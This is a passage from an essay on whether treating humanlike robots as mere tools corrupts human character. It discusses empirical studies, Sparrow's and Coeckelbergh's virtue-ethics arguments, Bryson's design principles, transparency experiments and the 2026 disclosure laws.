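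In 2023, Lukas Lengersdorff and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether violent games cause a loss of empathy. They assigned 89 young men with little or no experience of violent games to play either a violent game or a non-violent version of it, in several sessions over two weeks. Before and after, the men lay in a brain scanner while another person apparently received painful electric shocks. Neither the scans nor the men's own ratings suggested that the violent game had reduced their empathy, and the statistical evidence was stronger for no effect than for the effects the researchers had considered plausible. The researchers cautioned that longer play or more vulnerable players might give a different result.

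This should encourage defenders of the tool view, since killing hundreds of realistic characters seems more likely to corrode empathy than switching off a robot. But robots could have an effect that games lack, because habits probably spread more easily between similar situations. A player kills by pressing buttons, in a story that ends when the console goes off, whereas a robot's owner uses the same voice, and perhaps the same hand, that he uses with his family, in the same kitchen.

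### Suppressed compassion and doctors' reactions to pain

None of this research involved asking people to override their empathy, the step the corruption argument depends on. But in a 2012 experiment, Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne showed participants pictures of homeless people, crying children and others who were suffering, and told some participants to suppress any compassion they felt. Those participants afterwards tended either to care less about being moral or to think that moral rules could bend. Cameron and Payne suggest that these participants had noticed a conflict between their values and their lack of compassion, and had relaxed their values to resolve it.

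This effect would explain how the harm critics fear could arise, if it also occurred every evening in someone who switches off a pleading robot. But the people in Cameron and Payne's pictures were really suffering, so participants who suppressed compassion for them had reason to feel uneasy. The robot's owner believes that nobody is suffering, so he has no conflict to resolve unless part of him thinks otherwise. Cameron and Payne also asked participants about their values immediately afterwards, and did not observe how they treated anyone.

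Doctors spend years overriding their reactions to other people's pain. In 2010, Jean Decety and colleagues recorded the brain activity of doctors and non-doctors as they looked at photographs of a needle pricking someone's skin or a cotton bud touching it. The non-doctors' brains responded differently to the two kinds of picture, but the researchers detected no such difference in the doctors. This supports the premise that people who repeatedly override a reaction come to feel it less, although people who don't mind needles may be more likely to study medicine.

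The doctors, though, had got used to the same thing the pictures showed, needles going into human skin. A robot's owner gets used to a machine's complaints, and for this to carry over, the owner would have to become insensitive to people's distress as well. The experiment also measured only the flinch, so it doesn't show that the doctors cared less about their patients.

### A decisive trial

A trial could settle most of this. Researchers would give several hundred adults the same humanlike robot, one that sometimes complains or asks to stay on. They would randomly assign half to treat it considerately and half to treat it brusquely, by giving curt orders, ignoring its complaints and switching it off while it pleaded. After six months or so, they would measure how much each group's empathy towards people had changed. The robots could record whether participants followed the instructions.

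The researchers would need to measure concern as well as flinching. They could film people's faces while they watched someone in pain, and give them a chance to help a stranger in a way that requires some sacrifice. Questionnaires would be less useful, because someone who has spent six months being rude on instruction can guess what the researchers expect. Colleagues could rate how each participant treats them without knowing which group he was in, but his family would know because they would have heard him with the robot.

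How many people the trial needs depends on the smallest difference worth finding. A reasonable choice is 0.2 standard deviations, which for two equal groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, and is a little less than the 0.24 that Tey and her colleagues found. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want 80 per cent power, meaning that they would detect a real difference of that size four times in five. The number of people required in each group is then approximately

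n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. So the trial needs about 390 people a group, or nearly 800 robots in all. If 15 per cent dropped out, as in the Replika trial, the researchers would need to start with about 460 a group. Measuring empathy at the start would reduce the number needed, because the researchers could adjust for initial differences between people. If the scores before and after had a correlation of 0.7, about 200 a group would be enough.

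A third group, who used the robot however they liked, would show whether brusque use had made people worse or considerate use had made them better, which the ChatGPT experiment could not. Using a chatbot would be far cheaper, but participants would have no physical robot in the room to ignore or switch off. Few ethics committees would let researchers tell children to be rude for six months, so the trial would leave out children, whom carry-over might affect most.

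If the two full-sized groups had equal results, the margin of error would still be about 0.14 standard deviations either way. Critics could still believe in a smaller effect, but it would be a weak reason for the man to lie awake listening to his robot.

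## Cruelty to a robot as a sign of character

Even if such a trial found no carry-over, many people would still think badly of a man who bought a robot dog to hear it scream. The expressive argument is meant to justify that reaction. The claim is that cruelty to a robot shows a vice in the person, however he goes on to treat people or animals.

Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, argued that simulating rape with a humanoid robot can reflect badly on a man's character. Character includes what a person tends to feel, want and enjoy, so a fantasy can count against him even if he will never act on it. Because character shows only over time, the argument applies mainly to someone who repeatedly takes pleasure in such acts. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, applied the same reasoning to cruelty in general. He argued that only a cruel person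 would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot, so "viciousness towards robots is real viciousness". He suspects that cruelty to robots also leads to cruelty to people, but wanted an argument that did not depend on this.

An act can be a sign of a vice without being wrong. If a man who hits a robot is already cruel, it isn't obvious what he would gain by stopping, just as covering a rash doesn't cure measles. A virtue ethicist can answer that enjoying apparent suffering is part of being cruel, so a man who indulges that pleasure is being cruel, not merely showing a sign of cruelty. That seems right, but it means the argument condemns his enjoyment much more clearly than it condemns hitting the robot.

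Sparrow cites the philosopher Stephen Kershnar, who argues that pleasure in imagining immoral acts need not reflect badly on anyone's character. Others place games and fiction inside a "magic circle" where ordinary moral judgement does not apply. Sparrow has some sympathy with them, since art would be fraught if every thought it prompted counted as a real commitment, but he points out that people condemn racist representations. It also matters what someone is enjoying, because a reader who relishes a fictional murderer may be enjoying the plot or the wit, while a man who makes a robot scream every evening has little to enjoy except the screaming.

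### Three imaginary cases

Not everyone who watched the Spot video thought the kick was wrong, so Sparrow adds three cases that he expects to trouble more people.

In the first case, a man beats a robot dog that looks much more like a real dog than Spot does and can flinch, cower and cry out. He grows more and more enraged and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. He owns the robot and bought it for this purpose, so he has no engineering reason to hit it and violates nobody's property rights. The argument also can't be about pleasure alone, because this man seems furious rather than amused, and his vice may be uncontrolled anger as much as cruelty.

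In the second case, a man has two robot butlers, one white and one black. He speaks politely to the white one, but orders the black one about, swears at it and sometimes beats it. Most people would call this racist, and probably would even if he never hit the robot, because he treats the two so differently. Of the three cases, this is the closest to everyday use of a robot. But if he were equally brusque with both butlers, the evidence of racism would disappear, and only the beatings would still look vicious.

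In the third case, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow thinks this would be wrong even if you never found out. He also argues that your distress can't be what makes it wrong, because it is hard to see why you should be so upset if the act were innocent. The case shows that a robot can represent a particular person. It is weaker evidence about character, though, because your former partner may be wronging you directly by using your likeness this way, as he might by secretly making a sexual picture of you.

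All three cases depend on what the robot represents. In 2017 Sparrow argued that the community decides this, much as speakers of a language decide what a word means. On this view, a man who desires a woman-shaped robot only as a robot still performs an act that represents sex with a woman. This is a reasonable account of what an act communicates to others, but it fits poorly with an argument about character. If a man thumps his robot dog as he would thump a vending machine, his neighbours may see it as beating a dog, but their interpretation can't make him cruel. They could fairly criticise him for not caring how it looks to their children. To call him cruel, they would need to know what the robot represents to him.

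### Why kindness to a robot earns no credit

Sparrow finds nothing to admire when an owner pats her robot dog every day, takes it for walks, gives it treats and speaks to it gently. He allows that the practice might make her kinder to real dogs, but denies that her treatment of the robot is itself kind. If cruelty to a robot is real cruelty, we might expect gentle treatment of one to be real kindness, and Sparrow gives two explanations for the asymmetry.

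People are rightly more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice, because there are more ways to go wrong than to go right, and overlooking a vice harms a community more than failing to praise a virtue. Sparrow illustrates this by noting that we judge a bungled murder attempt to be nearly as bad as murder, but when someone's attempt to help is hopelessly incompetent, we start to doubt that he cared. Similarly, cruelty to a robot shows a cruel disposition even though it can't hurt the robot.

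The comparison with attempted murder is misleading, however. The would-be murderer believes he can kill his victim, while the man with the baseball bat knows he can't hurt the robot, so he isn't trying to. He is more like someone who sticks pins in a doll without believing in voodoo. That can still be nasty if he enjoys imagining the pain, but then the imagining makes it nasty, and the comparison with attempted murder doesn't help explain why.

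Sparrow's second explanation relies on practical wisdom. In Aristotle's ethics, this is an understanding of what is good and how the world works, and every virtue requires it. Kindness aims at someone's welfare, and a person with practical wisdom knows that a robot has none, so they would not try to be kind to it. Cruelty does not require practical wisdom, since a fool can be cruel. A person can therefore be truly cruel to a robot but not truly kind to it.

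He makes an exception for spontaneous reactions. Someone who winces when a man kicks a robot dog may be reacting out of concern for real dogs, which the robot brings to mind, and the wince is then evidence of a kind disposition. He also allows that kindness may be genuine when someone reasonably mistakes a robot for a real animal. The answer depends on whether we judge that person's practical wisdom by what they could have known or by the facts, which he leaves open. In 2020 he thought engineers were a long way from building robots that could fool anyone for more than a moment.

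The exception allows a defender of the tool view to think well of the people who winced at Spot without believing that anyone owed Spot anything. But Sparrow doesn't extend it to deliberate actions. He finds it hard to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs, and suspects the owner of substituting a representation for the real thing. This is too strict. A man whose dog has died might stroke a robot copy of it because he misses the dog, just as people kiss photographs. His affection is for the real dog, and he knows that the copy is a robot.

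### Coeckelbergh's reply

Coeckelbergh (2021) rejects this asymmetry in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue*, arguing that if people condemn vice more readily than they praise virtue, they ought to praise virtue more. He is right that how people judge doesn't show how they should judge. But Sparrow also gave a reason for the asymmetry, that overlooking vice does more damage than overlooking virtue, and Coeckelbergh does not answer it.

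His main objection is that vice needs practical wisdom too. A person who sets out to do harm has to know enough about the world to do it, and has to know that it is wrong, because otherwise we would excuse him. So if a mistake about the robot can prevent kindness from being a virtue, a similar mistake should prevent cruelty from being a vice.

This shows that vice requires knowledge, but not that it requires practical wisdom. Aristotle distinguished wisdom from mere cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one happens to have. A torturer has to know what hurts, but he needn't understand what makes a life good. Coeckelbergh's demand that we count both kindness and cruelty to robots as real could also help defenders of the tool view. They could agree that the two must be treated alike and say that neither is real, because a robot can't suffer or benefit. Critics would then have to base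 their case on the cruel person's pleasure, which is real whatever the robot feels.

Coeckelbergh also compares kindness to a robot with a pilot's training in a flight simulator. Someone could practise kindness on a robot, knowing what it is, in order to be kind to people later. But Sparrow never denied that practice might work. Whether it does depends on whether the kindness carries over to people. Pilots have an advantage here because the simulator's designers copied a real aeroplane's responses so that the skill would transfer.

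Two further objections concern what a person must believe correctly for their kindness to be a virtue. Someone might know that a remote-controlled robot is a machine but wrongly believe that it is intelligent, and Coeckelbergh asks whether one such false belief is enough to rule out virtue. Sparrow could answer that only beliefs about whether the robot can benefit matter. But then, as Coeckelbergh points out, we are again asking what properties the robot has, a question philosophers had turned to virtue partly to avoid. This matters little as long as everyone assumes that robots feel nothing. If a robot might feel something, we would have to find out whether it does before we could say whether kindness to it was a virtue.

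Coeckelbergh's own account of virtue relies less on what an individual believes. He takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre the idea that people acquire virtues within practices, meaning shared activities with a history and their own standards of excellence. From the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu he takes the idea that people absorb their society's bodily habits, such as ways of standing, moving and handling things, mostly without intending to. He compares this to choreography. When a child kicks a robot, Coeckelbergh thinks we should ask if he learned to kick things at home, at school or at his football club. On this view the child's vice is also a failure of the people and institutions around him, and he can unlearn it more easily if they help.

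This account explains well why the same kick can be a test in a laboratory and bullying in a playground. It is less helpful for deciding which practices are bad. A group of friends who met every week to smash robots might have a history, shared standards and considerable skill. To criticise them, we would have to say what is wrong with enjoying the smashing, or show that it affects how they treat others. Coeckelbergh says he isn't predicting future behaviour, but whether kicking robots and kicking dogs belong to the same habit depends partly on what people go on to do.

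### A test of the asymmetry

Sparrow regretted not having run an experiment, though people at his talks seemed to share his intuitions. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested those intuitions on 146 adults in the United States. The researchers wrote 40 very short stories about people and robots, at ten levels of moral permissibility for each of four classical virtues: prudence, justice, courage and temperance. In one of the least permissible stories, a man rapes a humanoid robot that cries and resists, and in one of the most permissible, a woman runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm.

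Each participant read the four stories at a single level. They rated the person in each story on 24 statements about virtue, then rated how permissible, right and praiseworthy the behaviour was, all on scales from 1 to 10. Wang and colleagues expected that, if Sparrow was right, virtue scores would fall steeply for bad behaviour and level off for good behaviour. A cubic curve fitted best of the seven kinds they tried, and accounted for about half of the variation in virtue scores. They describe this curve as symmetrical, and conclude that people praised kindness to robots as much as they condemned cruelty.

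The shape of the curve doesn't establish that. Every cubic curve is symmetrical about its point of inflection, but that point doesn't have to be in the neutral middle of the scale, where praise and blame would balance. A better reason to doubt the asymmetry is that a quadratic curve, which can bend in the way Sparrow's view suggests, accounted for at most half a percentage point more of the variation than a straight line did.

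Even this is weak evidence, because the permissibility scale was unreliable. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions. It is 1 when the answers agree perfectly, and most researchers want at least 0.7. For the three questions about permissibility it was 0.288, so their average is a poor measure, and the noise could hide a real bend in the curve. The 24 statements about virtue had the opposite problem, with answers so similar that participants seem to have judged each person as simply good or bad.

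The curve also compares two judgements of the same story, so it could be a straight line even if people gave kindness to robots little credit on both scales. The scores for individual stories are more informative. A woman who deliberately trips a cleaning robot and laughs scored 3.06 for justice, and one who shares her umbrella with a delivery robot scored 7.86. These scores are similar distances from the midpoint of 5.5 (2.44 below and 2.36 above), but they are weak evidence of symmetry because only about 15 people read each story and nobody knows whether sharing an umbrella is as good as tripping a robot is bad. Sharing the umbrella also helps whoever is waiting for the delivery. Several other stories involve people even more directly, such as one in which an overloaded factory robot injures a worker, so participants may have been judging how the character treated humans.

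The woman who ran into the fire scored 8.08 for courage. Sparrow would presumably say that she lacked practical wisdom, and Wang and colleagues remark that risking one's life for an object may be reckless. Since Sparrow set out to defend his intuitions as correct, he could accept that most people admire her and reply that they shouldn't. A better experiment could show that few people share his intuitions, and he would then have to rely entirely on his arguments.

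### A sadist, an engineer and an indifferent owner

The expressive argument works best against someone who hurts a robot because he likes to see it cower. People who watched Yang and colleagues' videos of the more lifelike robots often criticised the abuser's character. One thought it wrong "to get enjoyment out of harming something that can't harm you back", a judgement that doesn't depend on predicting what the abuser would do next.

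A sadist who enjoys hitting a robot sees it as a victim rather than a mere tool. He does use it for his own pleasure, as he might use a tool, but the pleasure depends on seeing it that way, and he would get none from hitting a toaster. Bryson could condemn him without changing her view of robots. She might even say that he would be less cruel if he took more seriously that the robot is a machine.

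An engineer who kicks a robot to test its balance wants to know whether it will stay up. He would be just as satisfied if it made no sound and looked nothing like a living thing. On Coeckelbergh's account, he is also taking part in a practice with its own standards, and a good test shows where the machine is weak without needlessly wrecking it. One viewer of Yang and colleagues' spider video similarly excused the damage as "excellent training on how a robot can still function despite damage". The engineer would be open to criticism if he already had his measurements and kept kicking because he liked to watch the robot stagger.

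An owner may also cause a robot's cries without enjoying them or having any particular reason to. He switches the robot off while it pleads, leaves it in a cupboard for a month and throws it out when a better model appears, and none of this bothers him. A participant in Yang and colleagues' research showed this attitude when asked who should be responsible for treating robots ethically, answering "who cares what someone does to one". In Wang and colleagues' experiment, readers gave a score of 5.15 for justice to a factory supervisor who deactivates underperforming robots without looking into repairs and shows little concern for them. That is close to the midpoint, so they considered him roughly neutral.

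### Whether indifference is ever a vice

The case against treating robots as mere tools depends on this owner, because he is the one who treats them that way. Sparrow's argument from enjoyment doesn't apply to him, since he takes no pleasure in how he treats the robot. A critic could reply that people can show bad character without enjoying what they do. A man who steps over an injured stranger because he is late for lunch is callous, even if he takes no pleasure in the stranger's pain.

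However, the man fails to respond to a stranger who needs help, whereas the robot has no needs. Sparrow denies credit to the woman who pampers her robot dog because a wise person would know that it can't benefit. By the same standard, the indifferent owner has understood his situation correctly, and if kindness to a robot is not a virtue, withholding it doesn't show a lack of virtue.

Critics can also argue that if wincing at a kicked robot is evidence that someone cares about dogs, not wincing might be evidence that he doesn't. Sparrow made a similar suggestion in 2017, writing that a person who feels no pleasure on imagining a good deed may lack virtue. Compassionate people's hesitation in the mallet experiment gives this some support, but Riek and others found no such link with general empathy. Someone may also fail to wince because he repairs robots for a living or was thinking about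 something else, so his behavior with dogs is better evidence of whether he cares about them.

Indifference to a robot can still be a vice when it extends to something that does matter. Suppose the owner hears whimpering from the cupboard and assumes it is the robot, although his neighbour's puppy has been missing since morning. If he doesn't bother to look, he is callous towards the puppy, even if the noise turns out to come from the robot. The man with two butlers shows contempt for black people, and would do so even if he only ignored the black robot and chatted with the white one. An owner can avoid both vices and still think of his robot as a tool.

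The expressive argument gives even less reason to criticise an owner who feels a pang when his robot pleads but switches it off anyway. He has the kindness that Sparrow sees in a wince, and enough practical wisdom to know that the robot can't benefit from his sympathy. If after some years he no longer felt anything when a real dog whimpered, he would have become callous. But that would be corruption, and critics would need evidence that it happens.

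## Designing robots that do not invite empathy

If builders made robots that nobody felt sorry for, owners would not have to override their sympathy. Joanna Bryson relies partly on this idea to answer the corruption argument, the best argument she knows against her position. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* cites the fourth of the UK's Principles of Robotics, which Bryson helped write. As she reads it, a robot's appearance should not deceive people into thinking it resembles a being that deserves empathy, and anyone concerned should be able to get a clear description of its goals and intelligence.

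A robot that looks like a filing cabinet may arouse no sympathy in the first place. But explaining how a robot works doesn't stop it from whimpering, so the explanation helps only if people feel less sympathy for the whimper once they know what causes it.

### The fourth principle

The principles came out of a meeting that two British research councils held in September 2010. The councils feared that the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, according to *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016). *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) addresses the people who design, sell and use robots, whereas Isaac Asimov's fictional laws were instructions for the robots themselves. The rules other than the fourth are that nobody should design robots as weapons, except for national security; humans are responsible for what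 robots do and should keep them within the law; robots are products and should be safe and secure; and people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. The group intended the rules to inform debate, not to serve as hard law.

The fourth rule took longest to phrase. In the formal version, builders should not deceive vulnerable users to exploit them, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". In the version for the general public, the rule is only that nobody should use "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit such users.

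Both versions allow a robot to seem to have feelings. Boden and colleagues welcome robot toys that comfort people who can't keep a pet. They worry about a manufacturer who tells an attached owner that the robot has needs, and then charges for them. Their remedy is to let users "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, perhaps by looking the robot up in a public register. Bryson adds that the group thought even indirect access, through the internet, to documentation about how the robot's "mind" works would be enough for the buyer. A Paro with a good online manual would meet that standard.

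The rule therefore protects an owner's finances better than it protects her character. Bryson's own example of what it should prevent is someone hiring a house sitter so that the robot won't be lonely. Reading a manual might change that person's mind, but it would do little for an owner who already knows that her robot feels nothing and still finds it hard to switch off.

### Bryson's rules for builders

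In her 2010 chapter, Bryson asked for more. She gave builders four rules:

- back up the robot's memory continuously at another site, so that nobody fears it will die;
- mass-produce its body from a standard design, so that no single machine is irreplaceable;
- avoid a human form if possible, so that people are less inclined to think of it as human;
- let owners see the program as well as the friendly interface, so that they can replace a human picture of the robot with an accurate one.

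The rules about memory and bodies would ensure that nobody hesitates over whether to save a robot or a person from a burning building. They might also have comforted the Aibo owners who lost Sony's support, because the old memories could have been moved to a new body. But the rules address only the fear of losing the robot. A backup would not have made Nao's plea not to be switched off any less pitiful. Replaceable bodies also weaken one of Bryson's own reasons for not smashing a robot, that doing so wastes a useful machine.

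The rule against human form has better support from the experiments on appearance, but its effect would be limited. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), researchers asked people how they would expect a household robot to explain its actions. The more human the robot looked, the more the expected explanations referred to things like thoughts and desires. But such explanations were common even for the least humanlike robot. The researchers suspect this was because they had described the robot as working around the house by itself and being able to give reasons. They didn't ask whether anyone believed the robot had a mind, so the explanations may have been partly a manner of speaking.

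A builder can leave off a robot's face but not all of its behaviour, because a robot that did nothing by itself would be of little use. Some of Bryson's own suggestions would tempt people to anthropomorphise robots. She imagines a household assistant with a personality, which appears on whichever screen is nearest. She also thinks it might be sensible to program a robot to detect ill treatment and avoid whoever is responsible until its owner knows. The robot could do this without suffering, as she says, but a machine that backs away from the man who has just hit it will look frightened, whatever its shape. Soldiers have mourned bomb-disposal robots that had no face and did nothing so expressive.

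It would be easier to build robots that do not cry or beg, a rule missing from Bryson's list. Designers programmed Pleo to cry and Nao to beg, and people switched Nao off sooner when it did not beg. A silent robot might still arouse some pity by the way it moves, as Spot did, but its owner would have less pity to override when switching it off.

If builders managed to make robots that nobody anthropomorphised, the corruption argument would lose most of its force. In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) argue that people should give social robots moral consideration. But even they accept that abusing a robot would not breed vice if people didn't anthropomorphise it, because they would hardly see what they were doing as abuse.

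### Robots that need to arouse feeling

Cappuccio and colleagues object that this solution would defeat the purpose of many social robots. They point out that a robot has to win the trust and cooperation of a child, an elderly person or a patient with disabilities, and does so by being something like a companion. A Paro, for example, would not soothe people if they felt no more for it than for a cushion.

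Some roboticists had made a similar complaint about the fourth principle, saying that a robot has to deceive lonely people to make them feel less lonely. Bryson answers that experiments could settle this. Her critics would first have to show that only deception can engage people's emotions. She doubts that, because people respond strongly to fictional characters and to objects that plainly can't think. If deception did prove necessary, people could then debate whether the benefits justified it.

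Bryson is probably right that a robot can comfort people without fooling them. But a companion robot that doesn't deceive its users still has to arouse feelings in them, and they might need to override those feelings. Her answer to the roboticists therefore implies that therapy robots, at least, can't be designed so that nobody feels for them.

Suppressing empathy for robots may matter less than it seems, because the people companies build these robots for mostly act on their feelings, as a care home resident does when she strokes her Paro. The nurse who takes the robot away to clean it may have to ignore its cries, but she spends the rest of her shift responding to people who can suffer.

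A robot can clear the table without inspiring affection, but its manufacturer may still want to give it big eyes and a sweet voice, since people like to buy things they find endearing. Bryson noted in 2010 that companies had already exploited people's empathy with the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet. Manufacturers that followed a voluntary rule against such features would give up a selling point, and those that ignored it might sell more robots.

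The alternative to changing robots is for people to train themselves not to anthropomorphise them. Cappuccio and colleagues warn that this training may damage people's empathy and emotional intelligence, because they use the same social abilities to understand each other. They offer no measurements of such damage. If they are right, though, it is a reason to prefer plainer robots, since people would not need training to avoid anthropomorphising them.

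### Explaining how a robot works

Builders who can't make a robot less appealing can still explain how it works. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested this with R5, a small robot on tracks that roams looking for people. Its program ranks six goals, such as avoiding obstacles, protecting its motors and going to sleep to save its battery. They built a display that lit up whichever goal the robot was pursuing.

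In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, about half of them with the display. They described what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who didn't know which video they had seen scored their answers from 0 to 6. The average was 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it. In the second experiment, 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself, and the averages were 1.89 without the display and 3.52 with it. People understood R5 much better with the display, though many still understood it poorly; one viewer with a degree in science or a related subject wondered whether it was going to throw something into a bucket.

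Wortham and colleagues had expected that people who understood the robot better would be less likely to describe it in human terms. Instead, 15 of the 23 people who saw the video with the display said that the robot was thinking, compared with 8 of the 22 who saw it without. The difference barely reached statistical significance. It was smaller among people who watched the real robot, and there it could easily have been due to chance. Viewers may have learned from the display that the robot was doing more than they had supposed.

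The display did not make people cooler towards the robot either. At the science centre, 12 of the 27 people who saw it said they felt happy, compared with 5 of the 28 who didn't see it. The overall increase in reported emotion narrowly missed statistical significance. These experiments don't show whether the display would have made a cry easier to ignore, because nobody hurt R5 and feeling happy while watching a robot isn't the same as pitying it. But they don't support the idea that people feel less for a robot once they can see how it works.

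Other ways of explaining a robot have practical benefits. Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, found that hearing a robot speak its decisions aloud improved people's understanding of it about as much as a visual display did. But a robot that mutters to itself might also seem more like a person. Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021), in *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency*, let people without a computing background program a simulated robot through a visual interface, which is close to the access Bryson wants owners to have. They learned more about how the robot worked, and people who knew more were better at getting it to do its task. Anthropomorphism seemed to get in the way. This gives owners a self-interested reason to see their robots as machines, whatever effect that has on their character.

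But Hindemith and colleagues kept their robot's control system simple so that beginners could follow it. An owner can make sense of six ranked goals on a screen. If a large neural network controls her robot, she will mostly see a very long list of numbers when she opens the program. Someone would have to write her a simpler account, and she would have to trust it. Even with a simpler machine, builders can't assume that users will see what the design was meant to reveal. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) found, for example, that making a robot more predictable affected more than how predictable people thought it was.

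### What children make of the explanation

*Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) describes two discouraging early experiments with children. In one, children attributed feelings and free will to a robot even after they had watched someone program it. In the other, children saw a robot's mental abilities the same way whether an adult had introduced it as a machine or as a friend. Van Straten and colleagues suspected that these explanations failed because children can believe that a robot is a machine and also that it has a mind, so they decided to tell children which human psychological capacities the robot lacked.

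The study's 144 participants, aged eight or nine, each spent about 12 minutes with the robot Nao, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. She told half of the children things such as what Nao could not do and that someone had put the story into its computer beforehand. She told the other half facts about the topic, such as that fairy tales often have dragons in them. Children who had learned about Nao's limits saw it as less alive, less humanlike and less similar to themselves, and they trusted it less, but they felt just as close to it as the other children did.

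In a later experiment with 276 children, *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told them that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. This time both trust and closeness fell, apparently because the children saw the robot as less human. Perhaps they found the statement more convincing coming from the robot. The size of the experiments could also explain the different results. The researchers had planned the earlier one to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller drop in closeness.

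Telling children the truth about a robot poses a problem for anyone who wants companion robots to be both honest and harmless, whether or not the children then feel less close to it. If they stay just as close, builders can provide the benefits of companionship without deceiving anyone, as van Straten argued in her thesis, according to the University of Amsterdam (2021), but the children would still have feelings to override. If they feel less close, they have less to override, but the robot may be less useful as a companion. The experiments don't show how large this trade-off is, because they didn't test whether children who knew about Nao's limits would find it easier to ignore its distress.

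### Disclosure rules in 2026

Some laws now require a limited form of honesty about AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people dealing directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant and well-informed person. China's rules on humanlike interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It required providers to remind users that they were talking to an AI and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Either set of rules could apply to a talking companion robot, though the European exception probably covers a robot dog that is visibly made of plastic. The UK takes a gentler approach with British Standard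 8611, a guide to ethical robot design that, as Bryson notes, lists both deception and anthropomorphism as hazards.

A notice that reads "this is an AI" helps someone who might mistake a chatbot for a person, but the woman who refused to sell her robot dog would learn nothing from it, because she already knew the dog was a robot.

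## Feeling for a robot while knowing it is a machine

Lila's owner knew that her robot dog was a machine but still felt guilty about neglecting it. Defenders of the tool view can reply that their view allows this guilt, because it concerns what people believe about a robot and how much time and money they spend on it, not what they feel. They can therefore deny the corruption argument's premise that treating a robot as a tool requires people to override their empathy.

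In her 2016 paper, Bryson writes that people should be able to feel engaged by a robot and still know that it has no moral status, as they can with fictional characters and plush toys. But because people can treat even a stuffed animal as if they owed it something, she doesn't trust their intuitions about what they owe robots.

She does want people to make well-informed decisions about their "emotional and financial investment", which suggests that owners can give a robot too much affection as well as spend too much money on it. Owners may pity a robot whenever it whimpers, but they should notice if they are becoming fonder of it than of a sister.

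Bryson states an aim, though, and doesn't explain how anyone can pity a thing they know feels nothing.

### Grief for Anna Karenina

Philosophers of art have a similar puzzle, the paradox of fiction. Readers pity Anna Karenina, and they know she never existed. Yet it seems that nobody can pity someone without believing that they exist and are suffering. These three claims can't all be true. One common solution is to reject the third and say that readers can pity Anna by imagining her misfortunes, without believing in them.

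*Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (Rodogno, 2016) uses work on this paradox to explain how people feel about robot pets. In a passage that Navon quotes, Rodogno suggests that when an owner is delighted by her robot dog's greeting, her delight is real even though she only imagines, and doesn't believe, that the dog is happy to see her.

If Rodogno is right, such owners aren't deceiving themselves. In *The march of the robot dogs*, Sparrow (2002) argued that lonely older people must systematically delude themselves about a robot pet to benefit much from it. He called this deplorable sentimentality and said it violates a weak duty to oneself to see the world accurately. But just as a reader can benefit from a novel without thinking it is true, the owner Rodogno describes can enjoy her robot's welcome without being mistaken about it.

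Navon thinks the comparison fails because a reader's relationship with Anna is temporary and passive, and exists only in the reader's mind. A robot responds to its owner, shares their space and stays for years.

The first difference doesn't matter much. A child who talks to a hand puppet gets an answer, and she can enjoy the conversation without believing that the puppet is alive. Sharing a room with the robot isn't decisive either, since the puppet is in the room too. Rodogno doesn't ask anyone to imagine away the physical relationship with a robot, which Navon says is impossible. The owner sees a real machine wag its tail and imagines only that it is happy.

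Living with a robot for years is a more serious problem. A novel ends and a puppet goes back in its box, so it is clear when the pretence stops. Even people who follow a television soap for decades watch it half an hour at a time. A household robot may start talking while its owner is cooking, and some of what it says is true and useful, like a reminder that he hasn't taken his pills. He can't treat everything it says as make-believe, and in time he may lose track of which parts are. Navon also cites Gerdes's fear that relationships with robots will gradually obscure relationships between people. Only long-term research could test this.

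Sweeney develops the comparison with fiction in her book *Social Robots*, arguing that people who engage with a robot create a "fictional overlay" that has wants, needs and desires. They can be attached to this character, and the attachment can enrich their lives, but it gives them no reason to grant the robot moral consideration. On this account, the machine really reminds the man about his pills, and only its concern for his health is fictional.

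### Robots as depictions

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2022), language and communication researchers Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer argue that people treat a social robot like a puppet, as a depiction of a character. Kermit the Frog, for example, is a depiction of a talking frog.

They distinguish three things that a viewer keeps track of. With Michelangelo's *David*, these are the piece of marble on a plinth; the part of the marble that represents a man to viewers, which excludes the plinth; and the scene they imagine, in which David prepares to fight Goliath. Someone with a Paro similarly has a machine, the features of it that represent a seal, and the seal she imagines. She can shift her attention between them. If the robot stops moving, she may wonder whether the seal has fallen asleep or the battery has died.

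Clark and Fischer describe a Danish woman they call Beth meeting a robot that serves drinks. When it said "Cheers!" in English, she lifted her glass and said "Cheers" back, though it had no arms to raise a glass of its own. Then she turned to a friend and spoke Danish, which would have been very rude had the robot been a person. Clark and Fischer conclude that she was dealing with a character one moment and an object the next.

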